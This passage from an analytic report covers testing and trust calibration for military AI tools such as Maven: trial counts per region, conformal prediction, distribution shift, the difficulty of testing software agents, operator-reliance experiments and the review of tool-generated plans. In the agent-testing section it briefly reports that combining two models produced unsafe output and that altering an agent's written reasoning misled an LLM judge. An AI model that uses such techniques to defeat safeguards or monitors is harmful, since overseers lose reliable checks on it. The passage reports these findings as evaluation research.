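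No newer figures are public. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* may contain some, but it is classified. Its public entry shows only that the report contains one recommendation, which is still open.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages Maven's computer vision, has started a pilot to accredit image-recognition models (DefenseScoop, 2024). MeriTalk later reported that the agency had written formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a summary sheet for each model, and had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme. This is progress, but it is unclear whether the card breaks accuracy down by condition, which an officer at a console would need.

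This kind of accreditation also covers only part of what Maven now does. Defense One reports that the Pentagon uses it for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data too. A good score for recognising trucks does not show whether a spare-parts forecast is reliable.

### How many trials a region needs

If the tool made no mistakes in 20 trials in the hills, that would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten, because a tool that fails that often would still get through 20 trials without a failure about 12% of the time.

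A tool with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. After 20 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. It takes about 60 clean trials to show that the rate is below 5%, about 300 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If one trial fails, it takes 93 trials in total to show that the rate is below 5%.

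The trials have to be independent. Sixty radar sweeps of one aircraft on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to sixty. If developers fix the tool after each failure and rerun the same cases, the second run doesn't count as clean, because the tool has been fitted to those cases. When testers examine many regions, some bad ones will pass by chance. If 20 regions all have a failure rate just above 5%, about one of them will pass.

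GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, advises that a test set be big enough to give statistically relevant results and representative of the data as a whole. For a regional map, these aims conflict. If a type of terrain accounts for one case in twenty, a representative sample of 400 cases includes it only 20 times. Even if the system predicts all 20 correctly, its failure rate on that terrain could still be 15%. Testers need to collect extra cases from rare but dangerous regions, then weight the results if they also want an overall failure rate.

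Sixty trials in each of 243 regions would come to 14,580 trials, more than most exercise programmes could supply. Testers can reduce this number by merging regions that they have good reason to think are alike. The commander can also restrict the tool's use where there is little evidence of how reliable it is. Probasco and colleagues similarly recommend that commanders set criteria for when and where a tool may be used and withdraw it when conditions change, much as commanders already adjust rules of engagement.

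Testing also depends on the contract. All five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Defense Department, reported difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials used an existing contract to buy an AI planning tool quickly, then found that the contract did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. A headquarters with similar terms could not require a new test after a software update.

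### Turning past errors into a prediction set

A forecast position is rarely exactly right, so counting failures doesn't work well, but a staff can use the size of past errors instead. Suppose a headquarters has 99 old two-hour forecasts of convoy positions and knows how far off each one was. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 6 kilometres. It then draws a circle with a 6-kilometre radius around the next forecast position. The circle is a prediction set, which is a set of possible outcomes with a stated chance of containing the true one, in this case 90%.

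The 90% comes from counting. The 99 sorted errors leave 100 slots for the next error: one below the smallest, one above the largest, and 98 in between. If the new case arises in the same way as the old ones, the next error is equally likely to land in any slot, and 90 of the 100 slots lie below the 90th error. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It doesn't depend on how the software works, so a staff can apply it to a supplier's sealed product. For 99% coverage, the staff would have to use the largest of the 99 errors, and higher coverage would require more data.

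The same method works for labels. For each of 99 past aircraft, the staff calculates one minus the probability that the tool gave to the correct label. If the 90th smallest result is 0.85, the prediction set for a new aircraft contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the tool rates an aircraft 55% airliner, 30% military transport, 10% bomber and 5% fighter, the set is "airliner or military transport". A set of four labels shows the officer that the data are not enough to identify the aircraft.

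The bomber is no longer in the set. The 90% is an average over all aircraft, so if bombers are rare, the sets could leave out nearly every real bomber and still meet the target. The same problem can arise with terrain. If four fifths of convoys are in open country, the 6-kilometre circle might contain 97.5% of those convoys but only 60% of the ones in the hills, and the average would still be 90%.

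Sorting the errors separately for each region fixes this by giving the hills their own, larger circle. For 90% coverage, each region needs at least nine past errors, and with only nine the radius is the largest error so far. Small samples also make the coverage uncertain. Even with 99 past errors, the true coverage of a particular circle is usually between 84% and 95%, because the errors in the sample can by chance be unusually small or large.

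### When conditions change

A distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which the tool was trained or tested. It undermines the slot argument, because the next error no longer arises in the same way as the old ones. If the enemy starts moving convoys at night on farm tracks, the errors may double while the circle stays at 6 kilometres and the display still shows "90%", although the true coverage is now unknown. Sorting errors by region does not help if the new behaviour falls in a region nobody has tested.

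Probasco and colleagues give civilian examples. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. It is not always easy for users to see that a model has got worse. A flood map with whole streets missing might look wrong to someone who knows the town, but a convoy forecast that is 12 kilometres off looks like any other forecast until the convoy's actual position is known.

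The labels that testers score predictions against can also go out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school building in Minab had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part software played in that strike, a tool tested against labels from before the wall would have been scored as correct for classifying the building as military. Someone has to check the labels against recent evidence from a separate source, or a tool that repeats their errors will be scored as accurate.

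A headquarters can look for a shift by continuing to score predictions once the tool is in service. If 90% circles do contain the true position 90% of the time, five or more misses in ten independent forecasts should happen only about once in every 600 sets of ten. But scoring reveals a shift only after the misses, and in an engagement the first miss may have serious consequences.

### Whether war supplies enough data

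All of these methods need past cases with known outcomes, which Probasco and colleagues argue are hard to get from war. They compare war with weather, which scientists have long measured with good instruments and which follows reasonably well-understood physical laws, yet forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Data on human decisions are much worse, and findings about one group may not apply to another.

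Some of the events that commanders most want to predict are rare. Records of uprisings number in the hundreds at most, and an enemy tries to hide its most valuable weapons. Even the data on friendly forces are skewed, because some units have poor communications and report their positions badly, while a single busy sensor can flood the system with reports from one small area. Simulation can fill gaps for missiles and ships, because engineers can test their mechanics, but it helps much less with political or social decisions that nobody knows how to model. Probasco and colleagues also cite a 2022 literature review, which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, had been adequately validated.

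Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to explain why some uncertainty about an enemy's next move would remain even with plentiful data. After enough tosses, an observer can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50% and still not know how the next toss will land. Similarly, a tool might be perfectly calibrated about an enemy who attacks half the time, but the commander would still have to prepare both for an attack and for no attack.

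Many useful tasks are much narrower than predicting a war, a point Probasco and colleagues largely accept. Their example of a tightly scoped tool calculates which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point, and testers can check the result by standing there. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land also relies on known physics and directly applicable data.

Other tasks fall between these and the uprisings, because they are partly about people but come up often enough to test. Convoy forecasts produce an outcome every few hours, and vehicle recognition produces even more. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps passed along 267 potential targets with Maven's help on its record day in support of Ukraine. If someone had later established what each one was, that day might have supplied the 60 trials needed for each of several regions. Such tasks are short of people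 to record outcomes, which a headquarters can address. The scarcity argument is much stronger for forecasts of rare decisions, such as whether a government will escalate, because a headquarters cannot wait for 60 comparable cases.

The argument also applies to general-purpose assistants. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one language-model product identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Each task would need its own test, and a conversational interface does not show users when they have moved from a tested task to an untested one.

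### Testing software agents

Software agents make testing even harder because they choose their own steps and tools. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 official and advisory documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What established tests assume | How agents weaken it |
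|---|---|
| Testers can sort the relevant behaviour into classes in advance | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents choose which sources to query |
| The connected tools and databases stay fixed | Agents can gain new connections after deployment |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences carry over into later steps and stored memory |
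| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation develops |
| Parts behave together as they did separately | Agents act on one another's free-text output |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents are opaque, change over time and leave less time to intervene |

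The first assumption matters when trying to map regions. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could reasonably classify both as "unit reassignment" and test only the harmless one.

Memory causes a different problem because an agent that maintains a map through several watches passes on its own earlier inferences together with the observations, and the officer coming on duty can't tell them apart. The accumulated memory also makes the agent behave differently than it did when it passed the test, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

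Testers also cannot judge a whole system by adding up the results for its parts. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who combined the two got unsafe output 43% of the time. They also cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

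In their view, only narrower claims can still be supported, and even these depend on test methods that are still maturing. Testers may be able to show that an agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define such limits by road type, weather and speed, though no enemy is trying to push a car outside them. Testers may also be able to show that they can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine. Some use another language model as the judge, which needs testing too. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

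Evidence can also support the claim that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out. Testers can measure how much results vary when they run the same task repeatedly with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Two staffs that give a planning agent identical inputs may receive different plans, and a commander should know how much those plans can differ.

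Some evidence about a system can only come from using it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that commanders keep renewing. Test results would expire under stated conditions, and a named authority would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For Agent Network, which the Pentagon has promised to test rigorously, this would mean publishing, or at least recording, which roles the tests covered and what would cause the results to expire.

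Richard and colleagues based their review on documents and a dozen interviews. They did not test any agents themselves, and classified programmes may already do better. The review also leaves out conventional machine learning, so it gives no reason to abandon regional testing for an ordinary track forecaster. It does not assess whether anyone could show that a person can supervise an agent, because that evidence would have to come from experiments with operators.

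## Matching the operator's trust to the tool's reliability

Test results only help if operators act on them. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a tool matches its reliability in the case at hand. An officer who accepts most vehicle identifications in clear weather and checks most of them in fog has well-calibrated trust, provided the tool is much less reliable in fog. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, describes calibration as a continuous process in which people keep evaluating a machine and adjusting their trust in it. He expects calibration mistakes to matter most in decision support, where a commander who relies on a recommended plan is also relying on the sensor analysis used to produce it.

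People have died both when operators trusted a system too much and when they trusted it too little. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the first mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, as an example of the second. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

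### Measuring reliance

What matters in a headquarters is how operators act when the tool is right and when it is wrong. A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure trust, but it doesn't record those actions.

Suppose officers review 200 vehicle identifications, half from open country and half from wooded hills. The tool labels each vehicle military or civilian, and the officer accepts or reverses the label. Afterwards, someone establishes what each vehicle was. The numbers are invented:

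| | Officer accepted | Officer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Open country, tool right (90 cases) | 68 | 22 |
| Open country, tool wrong (10 cases) | 2 | 8 |
| Wooded hills, tool right (50 cases) | 45 | 5 |
| Wooded hills, tool wrong (50 cases) | 25 | 25 |

The officers accepted 70 of the 100 labels in each region. The tool was right in 140 of the 200 cases, also 70%, so the officers' trust appears to match the tool's reliability exactly when only the totals are compared.

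The officers' trust did not match the tool's reliability in either region. In open country they rejected 22 correct labels and were right in 76 cases, whereas accepting every label would have made them right in 90. In the hills they accepted half of the wrong labels, which caused 25 of their 30 mistakes there. A warning to be more sceptical would help in the hills but make the results in open country worse.

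The acceptance rates in the table depend both on how well the officers can tell a right label from a wrong one and on how readily they accept labels in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve and measures skill as the distance between the two positions. In open country the officers accepted 76% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, a distance of about 1.5 standard deviations. In the hills the rates were 90% and 50%, a distance of about 1.3. Their skill is therefore similar in both places. The larger problem is that they accept labels more readily in the hills, where the tool is worse.

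With the same skill and a lean suited to a tool that is right 90% of the time, the officers would get about 91 of the 100 open-country cases right instead of 76. They would also catch only two or three of the tool's ten errors, where they now catch eight. That is a good trade if a mistake sends a truck down the wrong road, and possibly a terrible one if it launches a missile near an airway. Reliability alone therefore doesn't fix the right acceptance rate. (Nor should officers try to copy it. Someone who accepted a random 90% of the open-country labels would be right only 82% of the time.)

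An officer who has already recognised a truck and then accepts the label "truck" has agreed with the tool without relying on it. To separate reliance from agreement, researchers record the person's own answer first, then show the advice and count changes of mind. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it, and the procedure differs from the use of a tool like the Maven Smart System, where the label is on the screen before the analyst has formed a view.

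An accurate tool rarely gives wrong advice, so it takes many cases to see how officers respond to its errors. At 95% accuracy, 60 errors would take about 1,200 cases. Exercise staff can plant errors instead, as long as the planted errors resemble the tool's real ones.

How much an operator should rely on a tool depends on how accurate the operator is without it. In tests, experienced analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven's image recognition 60%, so the analysts had good reason to overrule it often. A newly arrived analyst who would be right 55% of the time without help had much less reason to do so.

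### West Point cadets and civilians

The most direct evidence on military users comes from a May 2025 survey of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues. The director of a compulsory introductory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey.

Each cadet decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile by comparing their wings and tails with a guide. The cadets did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each answer. The pictures in the five easier timed rounds showed enough detail to answer correctly, but some of the harder ones completely hid a decisive feature.

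After answering, the cadets usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was correct. The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 nine-country survey that used the same task.

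These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch on correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. But the percentages understate the risk in both groups because they are shares of all the rounds, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. In rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes, AI background, age and sex. For a commander who wants to know how often a cadet would accept a wrong identification, the relevant figure is about one in twelve.

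Most of the "rejections" in the bottom row were probably participants keeping a correct first answer, not algorithm aversion. The row counts every round in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch, even if their first answer was already right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as good, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were cadets keeping a correct answer. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6% of the rounds. Civilians got 52% right in practice, and the same calculation leaves about 300 real rejections, or 19%.

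That is a rough estimate, and time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers worse than in practice, which would raise their figure. But these counts can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups were about equally averse to correct advice. The cadets may well have been better on both measures. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

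Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. Across all the advice, AI and human, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. Civilians hardly distinguished the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust among the cadets, and it was a sensible response to the information they were given. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, which is no better than chance on a friend-or-enemy question. The study shows that cadets respond to a statement about testing, but its design could not show whether they would adjust to a tool's actual reliability, and do so separately for each region.

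The experiment has other limitations. The military participants were volunteer cadets, not serving officers. Matching a picture to a guide is much simpler than judging a track with a missing flight plan and a storm nearby. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have protected them from automation bias. The civilians took part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had knowingly used AI tools. The experiment also tested only one part of automation bias. Participants could change an answer only when advice appeared, so it could not test whether people miss a problem because the tool gave no alert.

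It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They scored higher on an index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), and Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may be responsible. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Selection, motivation or general military training could explain the gap equally well.

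### A little familiarity with AI

The civilian sample comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Its main finding was that people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know.

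If the curve holds for officers, a one-hour familiarisation briefing could make things worse by moving them from the cautious end to the peak. This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone. The survey also had few respondents at the far end of the curve. The average score on the index was 0.23, and only 25 of about 9,000 people got both knowledge questions fully right.

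The outcome is also a problem because the curve includes both switches that correct a mistake and switches that introduce one. A fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. One further result favours better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy after the AI suggested a correction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

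Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people switched after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This is roughly what good calibration requires, because people who cannot do the task should rely more on help. Calibration fails when confidence does not match ability, for instance when an experienced officer moves to a theatre where the aircraft are unfamiliar.

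### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023 he asked them to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including precision, degree of autonomy, purpose, civilian casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation also raised trust.

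These officers do not trust AI indiscriminately, and they say they care about accuracy. But civilian casualties, which have little to do with reliability, had the largest effect on trust. Moving from the lowest casualty level to the highest cut trust by 0.31, almost three times as much as the difference in precision did. The ratings apparently combine whether officers expect the system to work with whether they approve of what it would do. Both are worth knowing, but only the first is relevant to calibration.

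Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they say they don't trust. If a headquarters relies only on a staff survey that finds healthy scepticism, its staff could still be accepting nearly everything the system shows them.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

A useful remedy should make people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong. A remedy that only raises or lowers trust makes people accept more or less of both, so it reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

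The most obvious way to match trust to reliability is to tell operators how reliable the tool is, and combat identification is a good test of this. A soldier's identification device sends an electronic query, which a friendly soldier's transponder answers. An answer is strong evidence that the person is a friend, but no answer means only "unknown", since the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The unanswered challenge to the aircraft at the coastal air base is ambiguous in the same way. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people such an aid in a simulation, varied its reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. The informed half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as its reliability changed.

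An operator who knows only a tool's overall reliability still has to work out which cases are doubtful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change as conditions did. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. This is some of the better evidence for any remedy, because pilots are closer to military operators than students are, and because stalls, though simulated here, have real consequences in flight.

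In some other experiments, however, people did not rely on an aid even after learning how likely it was to be right. Vague descriptions of reliability also seem to have little effect. In the Horowitz and Kahn survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. The description mattered more to people who already had a fairly positive view of AI, while those with a negative view largely ignored it.

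The displayed reliability figure has to be specific to the region, because an overall figure would mislead an officer in the hills. A display might read "right in 41 of 50 past cases in fog at this range". Where testers have only three past cases, the display should show that count and leave out the percentage.

### Showing the tool's reasons and projections

Operators can also judge advice by looking at how the tool arrived at it. Researchers call this transparency, and a model from the US Army Research Laboratory divides it into three levels. The lowest level shows the software's aim, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds its forecast and how uncertain that forecast is. For the coastal air base, the display might show "recommends Battery 2" at the lowest level, then add "no reply, no flight plan, heading for the runway", and then "reaches the base in eight minutes; this forecast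 is often wrong near storms".

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels with people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a fallback. The recommended plan was the wrong choice in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. People chose better as the display showed more information, and they took no longer and had no increase in workload.

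A later experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also used uncrewed vehicles and compared transparency with direct feedback on participants' trust. Participants used both a more and a less transparent display to decide whether to agree with automated advice. When their trust was too high or too low, half of them also received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The more transparent display made their use of the advice more accurate and reduced decision time and workload. The feedback did not improve accuracy with either display.

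The feedback's failure matters because a reminder to be careful is the easiest measure for a headquarters to issue. The feedback probably failed because it showed that something was wrong with people's trust but did not identify which piece of advice was bad. An officer who sees "no flight plan", by contrast, has a specific fact to check and can telephone the civil air-traffic centre.

These experiments don't reveal that transparency can fail to expose an error when the operator has nothing to check the system's reasoning against. In the Mercado study, people did better because they could compare the agent's reasoning with something it had failed to take into account. But if the base's copy of the flight plans is an hour old, a display that lists "no flight plan" accurately shows the system's reasoning, and the officer has no reason to doubt it. Showing the age of the data would help with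 that fault, but only if someone anticipated it.

Explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that this can happen when explanations are simplistic or demand too much effort, particularly among people who know little about AI. The same review found that the best designs push users to verify the output independently. A fluent paragraph from a language model about why an aircraft is hostile may instead leave the officer feeling that someone has already done the checking.

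### Teaching where the tool fails

Displays take up space and attention, and an officer with 80 seconds may read very little of them, so officers have to learn the rest in training. This training is usually general education in AI, for which the surveys provide only thin and indirect evidence. There is somewhat better evidence for teaching people where their own tool fails.

In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) ran sixty command-and-control teams, each with one operator and two software agents, through scenarios that required them to detect and respond to threats. They studied systematic failures, which occur on particular kinds of task, so a person can learn to expect them. Operators who knew about the agents' reliability were better at correcting bad recommendations, and even a minimal idea of when to trust the agents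 helped.

When operators don't know how reliable each part of a system is, a fault in one part can undermine their trust in the rest, which researchers call the pull-down effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that the effect is avoidable. In a headquarters, a staff might stop using a good convoy forecast because the forecast of enemy intent on the same map has been wrong all week. Instructors can reduce that risk by teaching each function's track record separately.

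Trust also seems to depend on whether people see a tool's strengths or its weaknesses first. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the main colour in an image with the help of automated recommendations, whose reliability changed over 300 trials. People who began with an unreliable aid did not regain trust as it improved. In a second experiment, where the aid was right 70% of the time at the start and then improved, trust did rise. Identifying colours is very different from targeting, but the result suggests a risk in fielding an early version and planning to fix it later. If software improves within days, as the drone-video software did in 2017, its first users may still judge it by its earlier performance.

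### Practising with failures

A tired officer may know that a tool fails in the hills and still not check it there. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied how experiencing an aid's failures in training affects how much people check it. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses in training. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen failures checked significantly more, but still not everything, and the researchers concluded that this training reduces complacency without removing it.

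That seems to conflict with the colour experiment, in which early failures did lasting damage to trust. The two results are compatible if the failures in training are rare and come after people have seen the tool work, though nobody appears to have tested that sequence on military staffs.

At the coastal air base, an instructor might start with ordinary tracks over open sea, where the tool does well, then add airliners diverting around storms, some of which the tool wrongly forecasts as attacks. A few genuine attacks should also occur in the same weather. Otherwise the officers will learn to reject every warning near a storm, a form of algorithm aversion. The instructor can then fill in the four cells for each region and show the officers their own results. Scoring only the errors they caught would reward officers who reject every forecast.

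Operators would need to repeat this training after a major software update, because the tool's weaknesses may have changed. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the experiments here took minutes or hours, while a watch officer may go months without seeing the tool make a serious mistake.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

Some researchers think the field overemphasizes trust calibration. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that it suits only "small-world" problems, in which people know the possible situations, options and consequences. In "large-world" problems, which include most medical and strategic decisions, some of these are unknown and may be unknowable.

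In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail with a storm coming. A tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated, because the tool was right about the distance. But distance was the wrong criterion, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

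Benk and Sokol also distinguish between choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Relying on a tool is one way of deciding. Others include following a rule, taking a small reversible step, or asking someone else. Measuring trust calibration shows whether people delegate to the tool well, but not whether they should have delegated at all. Benk and Sokol add that calibration needs a stable standard of correctness, and that a tool can shift the standard by changing what its user wants.

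There are good replies to this objection, and Benk and Sokol accept some of them. They agree that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Much staff work consists of such problems, like identifying whether a vehicle is a fuel truck or predicting whether a convoy will reach a bridge by noon. Large-world decisions also have small-world parts. A commander who frames a campaign well can still lose vehicles in the river by accepting a wrong load limit for the bridge.

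It is also unclear what to measure instead. Benk and Sokol would judge how people reach a decision, but they offer no tested way to do this, and they admit that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. Guo and colleagues, in 2024, used decision theory to define calibration more rigorously. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has decided what each outcome is worth. They have a point, because calling the lean that gets 91 cases right the better one for the officers in open country assumes that every mistake is equally serious.

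Among military tools, the criticism applies most strongly to those that recommend a course of action. If the staff never learns how the rejected plans would have gone, no one can tell whether the tool was right, so an acceptance rate of 90% cannot be classed as over-reliance or under-reliance. Officers can still calibrate their trust in the plan's fuel estimate and arrival times, but they have to examine the plan itself to judge whether it serves the commander's purpose and whether a better one is missing from the tool's list.

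## Checking the plans a tool proposes

A plan is harder to check than a forecast. Several plans may be good enough, each with its own risks. Drinkall (2025) notes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of language models in simulated conflicts, that such decisions rarely have a single right answer. A plan can also fail even if all its figures are correct, because it rests on a false assumption about the enemy, so much of the reviewer's work is identifying the plan's assumptions.

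### A plan that works only if the enemy stays put

In an invented example, a commander orders 40 fuel trucks to leave at noon and reach a forward brigade by 18:00. The brigade needs at least 30 of them for the next day's attack. An enemy company holds a village near the valley road and could move to a ridge overlooking it. The planning tool predicts, with 80% probability, that the company will stay in the village, and compares two routes:

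| Route | Travel time | Trucks lost if the company stays | Trucks lost if it moves to the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 2 hours | 1 | 25 |
| Coast road | 4 hours | 4 | 4 |

The tool simulates only the more likely enemy behaviour. In that case it predicts the loss of one truck on the valley road and four on the coast road, so it recommends the valley. Both figures may be accurate, but if the company moves, only 15 trucks will arrive and the brigade will not be able to attack.

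### The order of checks

It makes sense to check the objective and constraints first, because the timings don't matter if the plan solves the wrong problem. The reviewer compares the commander's order with the tool's inputs. Here the tool minimised time and losses, but nobody had entered the 30-truck minimum. Constraints can be missing too. If the software has no rule against moving fuel through a town, it may route the column through one.

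The next thing to check is whether the plan is feasible, including whether the trucks have enough fuel, whether the bridge can carry them and whether the timings add up. These questions have right answers, so software can do much of the checking. The reviewer's job is to make sure that the important figures come from a source other than the tool. For example, the reviewer should check the bridge's load limit against an engineer's survey rather than look it up again in the tool's own database.

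The reviewer then writes down what the plan assumes the enemy will do and works out the result if the enemy does something else. Army staffs already do a version of this when they test each course of action against the enemy's most likely response, the most dangerous one, or both (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*). The fuel column's plan has to be tested against both. Using the tool's own 80% chance that the company stays put, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8 trucks on the valley road, against 4 on the coast road. The valley is better on average only if the chance of the company moving is below 12.5%, and few forecasts of intent are good enough to tell 12.5% from 20%. The average also doesn't show the one-in-five chance that the brigade doesn't get its fuel, which is more important.

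The 80% may be wrong once the plan begins, because it presumably comes from days when no fuel column was using the valley. If the enemy sees 40 trucks lining up, its company has a new reason to move to the ridge. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, since a storm doesn't react to the plan. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper by Thunderforge's main contractor, Scale AI, describes "optimal, pre-validated" plans based on thousands of simulation runs. Even that many runs don't help if the simulated company never moves in response to the trucks.

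For the fourth check, the reviewer supposes that the plan has failed and asks what probably caused the failure and whether anyone could have found out in time. Suppose the enemy company needs 45 minutes to reach the ridge, and the column is exposed from the 30th to the 60th minute of its journey. If a drone sees the company still in the village at minute 30, the company can't reach the ridge before minute 75, which is 15 minutes after the trucks have passed it. With the drone check, the plan depends on an observation rather than a forecast.

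The last check is for alternatives that the tool left out, and the drone makes one possible. The column could take the valley road to the last junction before the ridge, wait for the drone's report, and turn back to the coast road if the company has gone. Turning back would add an hour, but the trucks would still arrive by 17:00. If the drone is watching the right company, the average loss falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 trucks, and at least 36 get through whether or not the column turns back. The tool could not have proposed this plan because it compared only fixed routes.

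Commanders typically start with at least three courses of action, which Kott and colleagues say should differ in the forces used, the main effort or the terrain. By that standard, ten generated plans that use the same forces, main effort and valley road amount to one course of action, which can be harder to notice in a long list. Scale AI itself warns of "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, since these systems' recommendations can cut deliberation short or draw attention away from something important.

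### What the tests measured

Tests of planning tools have measured speed, the quality of the plans, or success against a live opponent. Only a test against a live opponent can show that the plan's assumption about the enemy is wrong.

| Test | Speed | Quality of plans | Live opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, early 2000s | Yes | Officers graded them on paper | No |
| RAID, 2005 | Yes | Not scored separately | Yes |
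| DASH 2 and 3, 2025 | Yes | Share of workable plans | None reported |
| Trial behind the 36% figure | Yes | Quality of the mission analysis only | None reported |

### CADET against staff officers

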